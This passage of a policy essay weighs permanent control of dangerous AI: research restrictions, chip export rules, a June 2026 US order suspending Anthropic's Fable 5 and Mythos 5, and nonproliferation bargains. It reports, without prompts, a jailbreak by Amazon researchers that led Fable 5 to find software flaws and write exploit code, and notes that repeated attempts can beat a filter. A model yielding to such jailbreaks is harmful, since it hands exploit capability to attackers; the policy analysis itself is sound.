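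This is why most of the plans also restrict research. Barnett and colleagues list measures that include banning certain lines of work, monitoring researchers' computers, and tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for. They hope to leave home computers alone, but say this may be impossible if dangerous models have already spread or come to need very little computing power. They acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after someone has built it would be more intrusive and might not be possible.

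### Enforcement that has to keep growing

Toner objects to permanent control because of this trend. In her imaginary world where a bomb needs less uranium every year, inspectors must watch more and more people and still miss more of what they are looking for. She expects the same of any serious attempt to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, and calls such a policy ineffective and damaging to freedom.

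Toner accepts the usual reply that her example applies only to fixed capabilities, not to the frontier. She thinks location features in chips are unlikely to stop terrorists but could help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI. However, this reply does not defend the three levers, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to use them against terrorists, who need only a fixed capability.

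The reply also works less well for a permanent halt than it seems. On the day a halt begins, the forbidden model is beyond the frontier and only a few companies could build it. But if the halt lasts, the forbidden level becomes a fixed capability too, and it gets cheaper to reach. Toner's objection then applies unless governments also stop the methods from improving or keep lowering the limit on computing power.

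The American chip controls have begun to develop as Toner predicts. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that officials used to advise that renting out computing power was outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The rule of November 2026 reversed this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that even chips already installed abroad can now need a new authorisation if the data centre's customers change. Exporters are also expected to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns those customers. In four years, enforcement has extended from shipments of chips to the ownership of companies that rent them. The rule still applies only to large amounts of computing power, which is far from covering gaming computers.

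### The interruption of June 2026

A hosted model should be the easiest kind of AI to control permanently, because its owner can cut off access at any time. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off access.

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model under two names. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter. The letter required a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order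 covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards.

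Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that when it repeated the test, every model it tried could write the same code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreign intelligence services could have gotten the same capabilities elsewhere while Fable 5 was withheld. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on one source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

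In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), sent on 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for his evidence. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. On 26 June, before any public answer to those questions, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A source told Reuters that more than 100 organisations had access, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic.

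Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter to block the technique Amazon found.

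The control lasted 18 days and got the government better safeguards and earlier access to future models. But the order could not separate the people it was aimed at from everyone else, and a permanent version would be very damaging. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born. Not all of them are foreign nationals, but a lasting ban would still keep many of the engineers who build these models from using them.

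The legal basis for a lasting ban is also uncertain. Export rules apply to things that cross a border, but a hosted model stays in the United States while customers abroad use it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that officials have not settled what counts as an export in such a case. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited authorises only interim controls.

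Safeguards also can't be relied on to stop every attempt. Anthropic reports that the new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. If one attempt in a hundred got through at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That would matter little for this technique, which exposed only minor flaws. Anthropic also monitors its users and can shut down attacks it detects. But the company believes that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

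### Concentrated access and harm that lasts

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to keep powerful AI in few hands makes society less safe. They think the knowledge needed to build capable models has spread too widely for such a policy to work. The attempt would also concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure, much as CrowdStrike's software was for its customers. They favour building resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A model asked to write a marketing e-mail has no information about whether the e-mail will be used for fraud, so they expect e-mail filters and other defences outside the model to do more good than restrictions on the model itself.

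The June order supports part of this argument, since a single letter cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair software. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that American allies also lost cyber capabilities. The organisations repairing software could fall back on older models, so the harm was probably modest.

Defenders of control reply that society cannot recover from everything. Maersk rebuilt its computer network in ten days after the NotPetya cyberattack, but people killed by an engineered pandemic cannot be brought back. Bostrom's hypothetical easy nukes are the extreme case, because they have no defence and could destroy cities faster than anyone could rebuild them. Defenders of control therefore consider it reasonable to accept some failures and learn from them when the threat is fraud or most hacking, but reckless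 when a weapon could kill a large part of humanity.

The reply is right about the stakes, but it does not show that control would work. If a capability will spread after five years whatever governments do, the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to spend those years on vaccines and protective equipment. Permanent control is the better choice only if no defence is possible and the control could last. Few known technologies clearly meet both conditions. Nuclear weapons come closest, since there is no good defence against a large attack and the fuel is still hard to make. Hacking tools meet neither condition, because defenders can repair software and the tools are easy to copy. Biological weapons fall in between.

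Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that if AI turns out to be less dangerous than Bostrom's black ball, strict controls will have made society more fragile for nothing. This is a good reason to prefer narrow restrictions that officials can reverse. It is a weaker objection to checking DNA orders, which costs little and would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a virus.

### Reducing the wish to build

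These ways of limiting supply become easier if fewer actors want the technology. States often want a dangerous weapon because they fear a rival, and a security guarantee can reduce that fear. American promises to defend allies helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but such a guarantee has to stay believable for as long as the weapon exists. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and the United States, Britain and Russia gave it security assurances. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it, but other governments will probably ask for more than assurances.

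Norms can also reduce demand. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders have come to regard using nuclear weapons as unthinkable, not just unwise. It is hard to tell how much the taboo has mattered, because fear of retaliation would have produced much the same restraint. Norms influence governments that care what others think of them, but have little effect on the few people who, in Bostrom's account, want destruction for its own sake. They therefore cannot replace policing for a weapon that anyone could make.

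A leader in a technology can also offer its rivals something in return for holding back. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, study a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and a lagging rival agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They have in mind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear power.

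Their mathematical model has two competing states. In each period, a state decides whether to do research and whether to share what it knows. Progress depends partly on luck. Each advance brings some benefit but may cause an accident that harms both states. The first state to reach a major milestone gains a large advantage at the other's expense. The states remember what happened earlier, so each can threaten to start racing again if the other breaks the agreement.

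Paying the follower to stay out of the race does not work in this model. If the leader pays a little every year, it will eventually get too far ahead for the follower to catch up, and will then stop paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge solves the problem because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that this can work even if neither side can fully check what the other is doing.

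Whether the bargain is possible depends on the gap between the two states. If early advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the follower not to compete as long as the follower is far enough behind. If early advances are more valuable and reaching the milestone first matters a great deal, the gap must sometimes fall in a middle range. The leader has no reason to share anything with a follower that is too far behind to be a threat, and a follower that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to stop competing.

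It is hard to say whether the United States and China are in the right range for such a deal on AI. The model measures the gap in units of research, which have no clear equivalent in practice, so a lag of a few months on benchmarks could count as small or large. The model also includes only the two states, and a bargain between them would not restrain a criminal group that could afford to train the same AI system a few years later.

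Sharing can also help the follower build what it has promised not to build. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. After that, exporters could at least refuse to sell the most sensitive equipment while continuing to sell ordinary power reactors. Separating the two would be harder in AI, because a method that makes a model better at writing software will often make it better at finding flaws to exploit.
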